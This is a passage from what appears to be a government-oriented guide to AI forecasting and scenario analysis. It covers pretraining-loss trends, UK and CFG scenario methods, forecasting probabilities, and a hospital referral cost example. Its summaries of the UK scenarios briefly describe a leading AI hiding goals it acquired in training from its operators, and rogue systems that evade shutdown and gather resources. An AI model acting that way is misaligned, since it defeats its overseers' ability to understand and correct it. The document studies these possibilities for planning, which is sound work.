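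One advantage of this range is that a team can watch power stations and chip factories being built years before the models arrive. But multiplying the trends assumes that they are independent, and the OECD cites conflicting research on that. Some of the best new algorithms help only in very large models, so a shortage of power might slow both the growth of compute and progress in algorithms. Effective compute also doesn't measure what a model can do. To turn a 16,000-fold rise into a forecast of abilities that a ministry can use, an analyst has to assume that the past relationship between inputs and performance will hold.

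### The break in pretraining loss

The best-known relationship of this kind concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to what actually came next. Researchers have found that it falls with training compute, *C*, roughly as

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *A* and *α* are positive constants fitted to past models. This is called a scaling law. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same proportion every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller and smaller.

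Loss has recently fallen faster across OpenAI's models than it did before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Pachocki published them because he wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line, or a scaling law with steady compute growth, would not have predicted this.

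A commenter called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the fast fall, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. On this view the fall is a catch-up and will end. This fits the timing well, though gw offers it only as the explanation that others have to beat. Alternatively, something lasting may have changed, such as AI now speeding up the research. In the horizon formula, a catch-up would raise *H*₀ once, while a lasting change would shorten *d*, and the table of 2030 figures shows how much the results would differ.

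Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, but traced this to reasoning models, which appeared well before the break in loss.

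The break has not shown up in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in a second index, MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until the indices show the break, a team has little reason to shorten *d* in its main calculation. It should still run a second calculation with a shorter *d*, because a base model that predicts text better may take some months of further training to become a more capable product.

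## Building scenarios from capability and other uncertainties

To answer its question, the skills ministry needs more than a date for a capability level. Even if agents can do a junior programmer's month of work by 2028, firms might still hire beginners because the law holds a person responsible for every change to their software. Scenario builders therefore combine capability with other critical uncertainties. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so they also need a way to discard most of them.

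The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) uses morphological analysis, listing the possible values of several factors and removing combinations whose values contradict each other.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with over 70 experts from universities, industry and government. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them under five headings: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. For each heading, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Under capability, for example, AI either improves gradually and still needs human oversight, or can set its own goals and improve itself. GO-Science calls reducing each heading to two outcomes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and restored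 the detail when it wrote the stories.

Five factors with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared the values in pairs, looking for any that could not plausibly occur together. Excluding one pair removes 2³ = 8 combinations, a quarter of the total, because the other three factors can still vary. If the team decided that low capability rules out high use, for example, it would remove all eight combinations that contain both, regardless of safety, access or geopolitics.

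Later exclusions usually remove fewer combinations, because earlier ones have already ruled out some of the same combinations. For example, if four excluded pairs link all five factors in a chain, with each pair sharing one outcome with the next, the list shrinks from 32 combinations to 24, then 20, 16 and 13.

GO-Science also arrived at 13, but its description of the method doesn't list the pairs it excluded or give their number. Outsiders therefore can't check the step that removed 19 of the 32 futures. Because a few judgements can remove that many futures, it is worth recording the reason for each judgement.

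Experts then voted on the 13 to help identify five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". This criterion is sensible for choosing test cases, but it could have excluded a likely but dull scenario in favor of a more unusual one.

### The scenarios of 2026

For the 2026 edition, the office separated AI's effect on jobs from the extent of its use, which made six factors. It scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and it describes five of them. The office says it used the same method as before but gives no new count of the combinations it excluded.

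The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

| Axis, from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
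| *Trajectory* | *Slows* | *Slows* | *Continues* | *Continues* | *Takes off* |
| Capability: from limited at long tasks to better than experts | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access: from a few costly suppliers to many affordable ones | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: from severe failures and misuse to reliable control | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: from limited to widespread, with great autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
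| Labour displacement: from helping workers to replacing them | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation: from conflict to shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Each axis runs from the lowest to the highest outcome the office finds plausible for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026, and a score of 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

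The scores come from the scenario narratives, and the office's figures are not always consistent. Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in an annex comparing the two editions. The difference hardly affects the story, but anyone selecting scenarios by score should also read the text.

In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and reach the limits of current designs. AI writes nearly all code, yet organisations give it little autonomy, partly because of legal liability and public opposition. AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century.

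In **Open Frontier**, the AI is nearly the same, but open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap systems that they can adapt, and criminals' attacks generally outpace the defences. AI spreads at roughly the pace of the internet in the early 2000s.

In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, and the economy booms.

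**Transformation Economy** has the same AI, but two US companies supply it to most users, and firms automate many jobs quickly. Only half of the workers replaced find new work. UK growth falls because people have less to spend and much of the profit goes abroad.

In **Take-Off**, AI has automated its own development. A partnership between the US government and leading US companies controls access to the best systems. The leading system has acquired its own goals in training and hides them from its operators. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows rapidly.

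The paired scenarios are the most useful part of this design. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so the ministry can see how much the outcome depends on factors other than capability, such as whether firms let agents work unsupervised.

However, the five scenarios differ less on the ministry's question than they do in their displacement scores. Firms cut junior jobs or junior hiring in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Augmented Growth brings many new jobs, but the office doesn't say whether beginners get them. If the ministry tested its training scheme against all five, the scheme might seem to fail in nearly all of them because nobody had written one in which it succeeds. The ministry needs a sixth scenario in which firms want more junior programmers.

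Comparing scores also won't reveal contradictions within a scenario. In Open Frontier, AI struggles with open-ended tasks and occasionally needs people to step in, yet rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and increase their own capabilities. Both might be possible, since AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity there, but the scenario should explain how.

### The Centre for Future Generations' method

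CFG, whose full name is the Centre for Future Generations, also used morphological analysis. It began work in August 2024, and the UK scenarios came out while its project was under way. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't:

- AI agents that reliably do well-defined office tasks
- automated AI research
- guardrails against misuse
- a method of alignment (making AI share its developer's goals) that works even when people can't judge the AI's output
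- a narrow US lead over China
- one developer clearly ahead of all others
- powerful open-weight models
- an escalating US–China race
- a binding international safety agreement

CFG gave most of these a threshold. For example, it counted AI research as automated if agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A later reader can check a threshold like this more easily than the UK description of AI as "embedded throughout businesses, the economy, and people's daily lives".

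The drawback is that each factor has only two values. In general, *k* factors with *v* values each give *v*^*k* combinations, and excluding one pair of values removes *v*^(*k*−2) of them, or one in *v*².

| Exercise | Factors | Values each | Combinations | Pairs of values to judge | Removed by one exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 | 8 (25%) |
| CFG, 2025 | 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 | 128 (25%) |
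| UK, 2026 | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 | 625 (4%) |

A finer scale takes more work to check, and each exclusion rules out a smaller share of the possible scenarios. A team can avoid this by using two values to choose the scenarios and five to describe them.

Unlike the UK office, CFG published examples of its exclusions, so outsiders can argue with them. It ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. The UK team evidently disagreed. In its Open Frontier scenario, AI progress has slowed and AI research is only partly automated, but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres, with export controls and cyberwarfare between states.

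CFG also rules out a clear front-runner combined with a narrow US lead unless there is an international agreement, but it describes the narrow lead inconsistently. It first defines "narrow" as a US lead of less than a year over China. On that definition, the exclusion makes sense if the front-runner is American, because a company can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. But when CFG explains the exclusion, it describes the US lead as at least a year, which is compatible with a clear American front-runner.

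CFG also discarded some plausible futures as less relevant to policy. For example, it left out a future in which nobody misuses powerful open-weight models on a large scale, because it thought misuse gives policymakers more to decide, not because it considered that future unlikely. This choice keeps the set of scenarios small, but it also makes open models look more dangerous than they would in a set chosen for plausibility alone.

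CFG's method differs most from the UK's in how it treats rapid uptake and job losses. CFG classed both as "downstream", meaning they depend largely on other factors, and left them off its list. The UK office made them two of its six axes. CFG's choice suits someone negotiating a safety agreement, because uptake would add little to the range of situations they face. For the skills ministry, the same choice would treat the main question as a by-product of AI progress.

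The two teams also differed in whether they consulted people from industry. CFG included nobody with a direct industry affiliation in its group of 20 experts, to keep the group independent of commercial interests. The UK's outside advisers in 2026 included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who may have given the UK team inside knowledge but made it somewhat less independent.

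After excluding combinations, CFG grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it revised after expert feedback. *The future of AI* presents them as five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. CFG's scenarios describe events year by year, while the UK office's focus on the situation in 2030.

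Year-by-year scenarios are good at showing how much can depend on a single event. In the Plateau scenario, progress has almost stalled by early 2027, and the leading company bets on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people get useful, affordable AI at a pace they can adapt to. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a comparable open-weight model four months later. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions in a wave of automated attacks.

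CFG also gives yearly figures for each scenario. For instance, training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in the take-off scenario. CFG derived these figures mainly from the stories, so they make the scenarios easier to compare but are not evidence for them.

### Framing errors

A scenario set can mislead even when every story in it is plausible, because readers seldom think about the combinations they never see.

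The UK glossary says that axes should be independent of each other, but an annex to the same report describes links between all six. For example, higher capability tends to reduce security because safety measures lag behind it. Some linkage is unavoidable, and the consistency check is meant to handle it. The team still has to judge how strong each link is, because it will keep impossible futures if it treats linked factors as independent and discard possible ones if it treats a loose link as firm.

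The UK scenarios probably tie adoption too closely to capability. In the table, every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption. The office says it generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more, since reliability builds trust and creates new uses. It also concedes that adoption could be low even if capability is high, because access is restricted or because laws, habits and organisations hinder use. Its own evidence makes this look quite plausible. In 2026 only about one UK firm in four used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. The ministry could add a scenario that scores 3 for capability and 1 for adoption, in which agents can do a beginner's work but most employers haven't reorganised to let them.

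The scenarios also omit highly capable AI that is widely available. No scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores above 3 for access. The office reasons that a few large companies will control the most advanced systems because these need so much computing power and data. But it also reports that open-weight models were only about three months behind closed ones. The 2023 set did include a scenario with highly capable, widely available AI, called Unpredictable Advanced AI.

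None of the six axes is about society as such. The office calls its framing "techno-political" and lists what policymakers may need to add, including loneliness, inequality, job quality and people's engagement in education. The narratives mention some of these, but a topic without an axis doesn't vary systematically across the scenarios. AI companions, for example, appear in Slow Burn and Take-Off, both times as a harm to young people. A department for social care that relied on the narratives would miss the possible benefit to isolated people, such as the elderly, which the office mentions in its evidence annex.

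The office also left out any new UK government policy, with good reason. If a scenario already included a retraining programme, nobody could use it to find out what happens without one. But GO-Science admitted in the first edition that it is "implausible" for the government to do nothing before 2030. The unemployment in Transformation Economy therefore shows what policy has to deal with, but it is a poor estimate of what people will experience.

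This rule made the first set of scenarios gloomy. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action, so GO-Science deliberately included no "largely benign or favourable" scenario. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to correct the balance, but that scenario does not strictly follow the rule. Its safety standards come from allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, and AI has transformed its public services. Both would require decisions by the UK government.

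### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

The UK office, the OECD and CFG decline to say how likely their scenarios are. CFG considered giving likelihoods, but wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

There is a technical reason for this refusal. Probabilities add up to 100 per cent only if the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the UK scenarios meet neither condition. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another, so a probability for a single scenario such as Slow Burn would not mean much.

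A more practical argument is that governments should prepare for some unlikely events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding. A busy minister who sees a scenario labelled "10 per cent" might skip it, even if it is the one that most needs a plan. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) likewise argues that planners can't simply follow the most likely forecast under deep uncertainty. But it criticises the UK scenarios for exploring possible worlds instead of what government must be able to do.

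The numbers might also be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues cite two surveys of AI researchers, taken a year apart. The median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier in the second survey, at 2047. Framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The best-known case for using probabilities is *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well people predict political events. It uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from triumph to implosion. A government can't prepare fully for all of them, so it needs to know which are more likely.

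They also argue that a good story distorts people's judgement. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, because one more thing has to happen, but often makes it feel more likely. People may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more probable than a war with China from any cause, although the second includes the first. The UK narratives contain dozens of such details, and even a story with only five events, each with a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, has a 17 per cent chance overall.

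Readers can still supply their own probabilities when a report leaves them out. They may give the most vivid story the best odds, or count the scenarios of each type. Of the five UK scenarios, two have slowing progress, two have continuing progress and one has a take-off. A reader could take these as odds of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, which the office did not intend.

Decisions also imply probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training scheme costs £60 million and brings benefits of £150 million if firms still hire beginners, and nothing if they don't. It is worth funding only if the chance that firms still hire beginners is above 40 per cent. A minister who approves it on these grounds has in effect judged that the chance is that high, even if nobody wrote it down. A rough forecast would be enough here, because the scheme is worth funding whether the chance is 60 or 70 per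 cent.

It is less certain how far ahead forecasts work. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing at three to five years, which would put 2030 near the limit. However, *Long range subjective probability* (2016) cautions that Tetlock's earlier study of political experts does not establish this. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but the study had no data that directly tested whether forecasting beyond three or five years was futile. The ministry's spring 2028 decision is well within either limit.

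Scoblic and Tetlock's solution is to forecast small events that would point towards one scenario or another, instead of the scenarios themselves. Each question has to be so precise that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. For the scenario "Triumphant China", one of their questions was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023.

The answers then shift the odds by a calculable amount. In an invented example, the ministry starts with equal odds that AI progress slows or continues. It asks whether a large software employer will close its graduate programme by the end of 2027, and judges the chance to be 30 per cent if progress slows and 80 per cent if it continues. If the employer does close it, the probability that progress is continuing rises to

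0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%.

If both chances had been 80 per cent, the closure would have taught the ministry nothing about AI progress, however dramatic the headlines.

Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman turn this idea into a procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team breaks each scenario down into drivers and signals, writes forecasting questions about the signals and keeps the most informative ones. It then uses the forecasts to update the scenarios, and rethinks them when an answer contradicts a key assumption. The approach is exploratory, and its weak point is the link between question and scenario, because the ministry can misjudge what the graduate programme's closure means even when the forecasters predict it correctly.

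The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the best objections are to assigning probabilities to whole scenarios, while the best arguments for probabilities concern narrower questions. The ministry can leave the five UK scenarios without probabilities and still assign them to the three capability trajectories, once it has set clear boundaries between the trajectories and added a category for anything else. Sarma and colleagues would also make the questions conditional, because an unconditional forecast doesn't show whether a policy would change the outcome. For example, the ministry could ask forecasters what share of the scheme's graduates would have programming jobs two years after finishing if it expands the scheme, and what share would if it doesn't.

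## Analysing opportunities and risks across the range

Scenarios describe whole worlds, but a department usually wants to know what AI could do for one of its own goals. At a November 2024 meeting summarised by the OECD (2025), members of its Expert Group on AI Futures discussed how to work this out for sectors such as health care and education. They suggested first describing future AI capabilities, then working out their effects on each sector.

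### A procedure in five steps

1. Name a public goal.
2. Break it into tasks.
3. State what ability and reliability each task needs.
4. List the other conditions: data, law, cost, trust and staff.
5. At each capability level, work out what becomes possible, who gains, who loses and what could go wrong.

The analysis starts with the goal because a team that starts with the technology will find uses for it whether or not those uses solve a problem. In a hypothetical example, a hospital receives 10,000 referral letters a year from family doctors. Specialists read each letter and mark it urgent or routine, and 500 of the patients really are urgent. A team whose goal is "use AI to sort referrals" will look only at the letters, but a team whose goal is "patients with a serious illness see a specialist within two weeks" will also notice any shortage of appointments.

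| Task | Reliability needed | Main other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read the letter and records | High, because every later task depends on it | Records that software can read |
| Ask for missing information | Moderate: a needless question wastes a few minutes | Family doctors who reply |
| Judge urgency | Very high for serious illness | Clear legal responsibility |
| Book the appointment | Moderate: staff can spot and reverse mistakes | Free appointments |
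| Inform the patient | High | Patients' trust |

Reliability has to be set for each task because errors accumulate. If AI did each of the five tasks correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete all five correctly for only 77 per cent of referrals.

### What errors cost

Suppose that missing an urgent patient costs £20,000 in extra treatment and harm, and that an unnecessary urgent appointment costs £200.

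| Who sorts the letters | Urgent patients missed | Routine patients marked urgent | Correct overall | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 50 | 950 | 90% | £1,190,000 |
| AI | 30 | 1,140 | 88% | £828,000 |
| Nobody: every letter marked routine | 500 | 0 | 95% | £10,000,000 |

The AI is less accurate than the specialists but does less damage, and the most accurate method does severe damage. A requirement such as "needs 90 per cent accuracy" is therefore almost useless for this task.

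The two costs also imply a rule for marking a letter urgent. If *p* is the chance that the patient is urgent, the hospital should do so when

*p* × £20,000 > (1 − *p*) × £200,

which works out at any chance above about 1 per cent. But the rule assumes that there is always another urgent appointment. The specialists marked 1,400 letters urgent and the AI marks 1,610. If the clinic has only 1,400 urgent appointments and fills them in order of arrival, 210 patients have to wait, and about 61 of them will be truly urgent. That is three times the 20 extra patients that the AI caught. The hospital would need to add appointments or rank the urgent letters before it gained anything.

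### Three capability levels

The capability levels come from the Government Office for Science's three trajectories. If progress slows, AI in 2030 is about as good as a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks, and people still have to step in now and then. The AI could summarise each letter, flag missing test results and suggest how urgent the case is, leaving the decision to a specialist. If this cuts reading time from five minutes a letter to two, it frees 500 hours a year, enough for 1,500 appointments of 20 minutes. Patients gain, and probably nobody loses a job. The main danger is that a summary leaves out an important symptom and the specialist, who no longer reads the letter, never finds out.

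If progress continues, AI could handle a referral from start to finish. It could ask the family doctor for a missing blood test, book the appointment, answer the patient's questions and chase people who don't turn up, while specialists check the urgent cases and a sample of the rest. Patients whose letters currently get lost between the family doctor and the specialist would benefit most. Booking clerks would lose work, and junior doctors would get less practice at judging urgency, which would matter when the system failed.

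Demand could rise too. In Transformation Economy, which has this level of capability, AI makes expert tasks such as legal drafting so easy that institutions can't cope. If every patient has an agent that can argue for a referral, the hospital might get 20,000 letters and still have the same 500 urgent patients.

If progress takes off, AI outperforms the specialists, and sorting letters may no longer be the right task. The family doctor's own system could diagnose many patients on the spot, so patients would queue for scanners and operating theatres instead. The possible benefits are largest in this case, but the AI's work is also hardest to check. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, people approve recommendations that they struggle to understand.

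AI may also become more capable without bringing any of the benefits. Suppose AI judges urgency as well as a specialist, but the law holds the specialist who signs the decision personally liable. A careful specialist will still read the whole letter, so the hospital saves no time, and it loses time if the specialist also reads the AI's reasons. Old computer systems can also prevent the benefits. In AI Disappoints, a scenario from the UK's first set, GO-Science describes companies that got little from AI because they hadn't organised their data for it and lacked the skills to fix this.

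For each task, the analyst should ask which condition is holding it back. If it is liability, the analyst can tell the minister that a better model won't help but a clearer law might.

### Why one analysis has to cover both

Departments often have one team analyse opportunities and another analyse risks. This works badly when both come from the same ability. For example, AI that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers break in.

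The UK scenarios show that AI's capability alone does little to determine how well defenders keep up with attackers. AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Slow Burn defenders generally keep pace because AI finds and fixes software flaws and writes new software with far fewer of them. In Open Frontier, defenders fall behind, and attackers can automate campaigns that last for weeks.

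Faster AI can leave defenders worse off even if it helps attackers and defenders equally. In a hypothetical case, a software company finds a flaw on day 4, and its customers take 30 days to install the repair, so they are safe from day 34. An attacker finds the same flaw on day 10 and needs two days to exploit it, so the customers are exposed for 22 days, from day 12 to day 34. If AI doubles the speed of everything except installation, the company finds the flaw on day 2 and customers are safe from day 32, but the attacker is ready on day 6, so the exposure grows to 26 days.

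If customers installed repairs in three days, they would be safe on day 5, before the attacker was ready. An opportunity team counting repaired flaws would probably recommend wide access to the AI, and a risk team counting attacks would probably recommend restricting it. Neither would have much reason to look at how quickly hospitals install updates, although that speed decides the outcome here.

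According to the OECD's summary, Alistair Nolan of the OECD told the Expert Group in September 2023 that a chemistry model built to make materials less toxic can also be used to make them more toxic. At the November 2024 meeting, one expert warned that bans on harmful uses could also block useful ones.

### What the OECD's experts put first

From August 2023, the OECD surveyed its Expert Group about the future benefits and risks of AI and possible policies. OECD staff drew up a list from research and earlier discussions, which members of the group added to and checked. The final list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions.

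The OECD did not say how many members had answered when it presented early results that September. Attendees included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, officials from Germany, Slovakia and Israel, staff from Intel and IBM, and campaigners from Access Now, a digital-rights group. None was listed as working for a hospital or a patients' organisation. The group later grew to more than 65 people. In June 2024, according to the OECD, one member proposed a broader survey on AI safety focused on academics and civil society, since governments already consult companies regularly.

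Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on two scales. Importance covered both the size of an effect and its probability. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will. The scores placed each item in one of four groups:

| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | Heightened attention needed | Policy opportunities |
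| **Low importance** | Not high priority | Nice to haves |

The OECD also calculated how much members disagreed about each item. But the importance rating, like the bioengineering panel's single score, could rank an unlikely catastrophe low. The OECD later planned a separate exercise in which experts and people with a good forecasting record would estimate probabilities.

Members worried that readers would take low actionability to mean low priority, and the OECD's next step gave them some reason to. Its staff sketched desirable and undesirable futures using only items in the top fifth for importance and the upper half for actionability. This would have excluded a grave risk that governments could do little about. Members also pointed out that the survey included little about the speed of AI progress and no separate question about adoption. Without adoption, a hospital can have a capable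 system and get no benefit from it.

The final report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), names ten priorities of each kind. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures* lists them by number, without saying that the order is a ranking. These are the first three of each:

| Benefits | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
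| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Restrictions or bans on harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races that neglect safety | Disclosure by AI developers |

Better health care and education come seventh among the benefits. Some subjects appear as both benefits and risks. AI might reduce inequality (benefit three) or increase it (risk ten), and it might make institutions more accountable (benefit ten) or less so (risk nine). For these subjects, a priority list is of little use to a minister because the outcome depends on who gets access and on what terms. The same question applies to the referral example, where the freed appointments could go to the patients who have waited longest or to those whose agents write the best letters.

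### What the public put first

GO-Science asked members of the public about its 2023 scenarios. With the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, it hired the research company Thinks, which recruited 32 people in three places. The participants had varied backgrounds and opinions of AI, and each took part in two workshops, one in person and one online.

In the first workshop, participants discussed the relative importance of AI's safety, capability, use and constraints. They then read summaries of the five scenarios, considered the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each, and discussed the four factors again. In the second workshop, they reviewed the researchers' analysis, chose the main opportunities and risks, and discussed who should act. GO-Science acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. Participants also had less chance to learn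 about the subject than in a full public dialogue.

The participants agreed that capability should never come at the expense of safety. Their greatest hope was for medicine, which fits the experts' emphasis on science and health. Their fears overlapped less with the experts'. They mainly feared mass unemployment, unfair sharing of the gains, more sophisticated crime, threats to safety, and the loss of skills, autonomy and contact with other people. The OECD's ten risks include cyberattacks and inequality but not unemployment or loneliness, although one of its ten policies is to prepare workers for disruption. Bias, which GO-Science named as a priority, was not among the participants' main fears.

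GO-Science and the participants differed most over AI Disappoints, a scenario in which AI brings only marginal gains in productivity. GO-Science treats this as a problem for living standards and the public finances, but the participants preferred it to the other four scenarios. "Society is still here, and jobs are still here," one of them said. Some were content to accept the wasted investment if it meant avoiding the other risks. The participants thought the dangers of Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the scenario with the greatest potential benefits, outweighed gains such as safer driverless cars.

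Thirty-two people can't represent a country, and the set-up pushed them towards caution. None of the five scenarios was favourable, as the facilitators reminded them, and one was about job losses. But GO-Science notes that they expressed more concern than excitement even before they saw the scenarios.

GO-Science mostly advises policymakers to communicate the benefits and safeguards better. That may help people who haven't heard of a benefit, but it assumes that the public would agree with the experts if it knew more. Someone who stands to lose a job and gain a slightly faster diagnosis could understand the scenarios and still prefer that AI progress fall short of expectations.

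### Which way the exercises lean

Most of this work focuses more on risks than on benefits. The OECD began with twice as many risks as benefits, and its experts rated the risks as somewhat more important. The final report has ten of each, which is about half of the benefits and a quarter of the 38 risks that remained after the OECD trimmed the list. Of the six "desirable futures" that its staff derived from the early results, five consist of controls, safety tools, cooperation or public oversight. The sixth is that AI's benefits, which are not specified, are widely shared.

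Counting items is a crude test, because people divide some subjects more finely than others. For example, "faster scientific breakthroughs" is one benefit but could include thousands of discoveries. The desirable futures are better evidence of an imbalance, because their purpose was to describe what governments should aim for.

The sponsor's aims seem to explain part of the difference between the two British scenario sets. GO-Science produced the first set, which had no favourable scenario, quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The more balanced 2026 edition was for general use across government. Two editions aren't enough to separate the sponsor's effect from that of three years of change in AI and politics, but the shift towards balance is consistent with the change in purpose.

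That explanation doesn't fit the OECD survey. The *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) states the aim as being to "maximise benefits and mitigate risk", which favours neither. Some of the experts blamed familiarity, because people find it easier to grasp something like AI safety than a benefit that doesn't exist yet. The British participants likewise found risks more tangible. If that is the cause, a neutral sponsor won't correct the imbalance, and the team has to build balance into the design. The OECD (2024) did this by combining safety and inclusion in a set of scenarios for global AI governance. There is one ideal future, one worst case and two in which the world achieves one aim at the expense of the other.

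A government exercise can reasonably give somewhat more attention to risks than to opportunities, because companies already search for profitable uses of AI and have less reason to look for harms that fall on other people. But companies also have little reason to look for benefits that nobody will pay for, such as better sorting of referrals in a poor district. A government that studies only the risks will miss these benefits too.

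### Bias, costs and the need for measurement

Scanners can identify bias in AI systems as a risk and track how it develops. The OECD gives the example of a system that screens job applications and learns from old hiring data to repeat past discrimination. GO-Science considers work on bias worthwhile in every scenario, partly because even suspected bias will hold back the use of AI. Scanners should therefore record both perceived bias, using complaints and opinion surveys, and actual bias, using test results broken down by group.

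A workshop cannot produce those test results. In the referral example, suppose that 400 of the 500 urgent patients belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority group. If the AI misses 12 of the 400 and 18 of the 100, it catches 94 per cent of urgent patients overall but misses 3 per cent of those in the majority group and 18 per cent of those in the minority group.

To find this out, the hospital has to follow real patients from both groups, including those marked routine, until it knows who was seriously ill. Even then, with only 100 urgent patients in the minority group, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 12 and 27 per cent. Another hospital with different patients would need its own test. Checking the AI against the specialists' past decisions would be quicker but could hide the problem. If the specialists had underrated the minority's symptoms, an AI that copied them would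 look accurate.

Agreed measures are often missing as well. GO-Science noted in its 2023 paper on the risks of frontier AI that there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous or helpful characteristics.

Naming a benefit doesn't show that it is worth the money either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people considered robots highly effective tools for hospitals. Nolan told the OECD's experts that most cost-benefit analyses nevertheless came out negative, and that the robots had trouble navigating and handling test samples of different shapes. An opportunity analysis from early 2020 could have correctly listed disinfection robots as something hospitals might use, without indicating that most cost-benefit analyses would be negative. On the invented figures, the referral system reduces the cost of errors by £362,000 a year, so if it costs £400,000 a year to run, it is worth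 the money only if it also saves enough of the specialists' time to make up the difference.

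## Using the results in government

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to help a department decide what to do once it knows what each level of AI capability could bring. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead to it. In stress-testing, they check how a policy would perform in each scenario. In the third, they ask how a sudden shock would affect their plans.

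### Backcasting

In its toolkit, the Government Office for Science divides backcasting into seven steps. It suggests that 8 to 16 people spend four to five hours on them over two workshops.

1. Introduce the preferred future.
2. Identify how it differs from the present.
3. Build a timeline of the changes needed, working back from the future.
4. Sort the changes by how far the department controls them.
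5. Plan the steps that it controls.
6. Work out how to influence the others.
7. Write an action plan.

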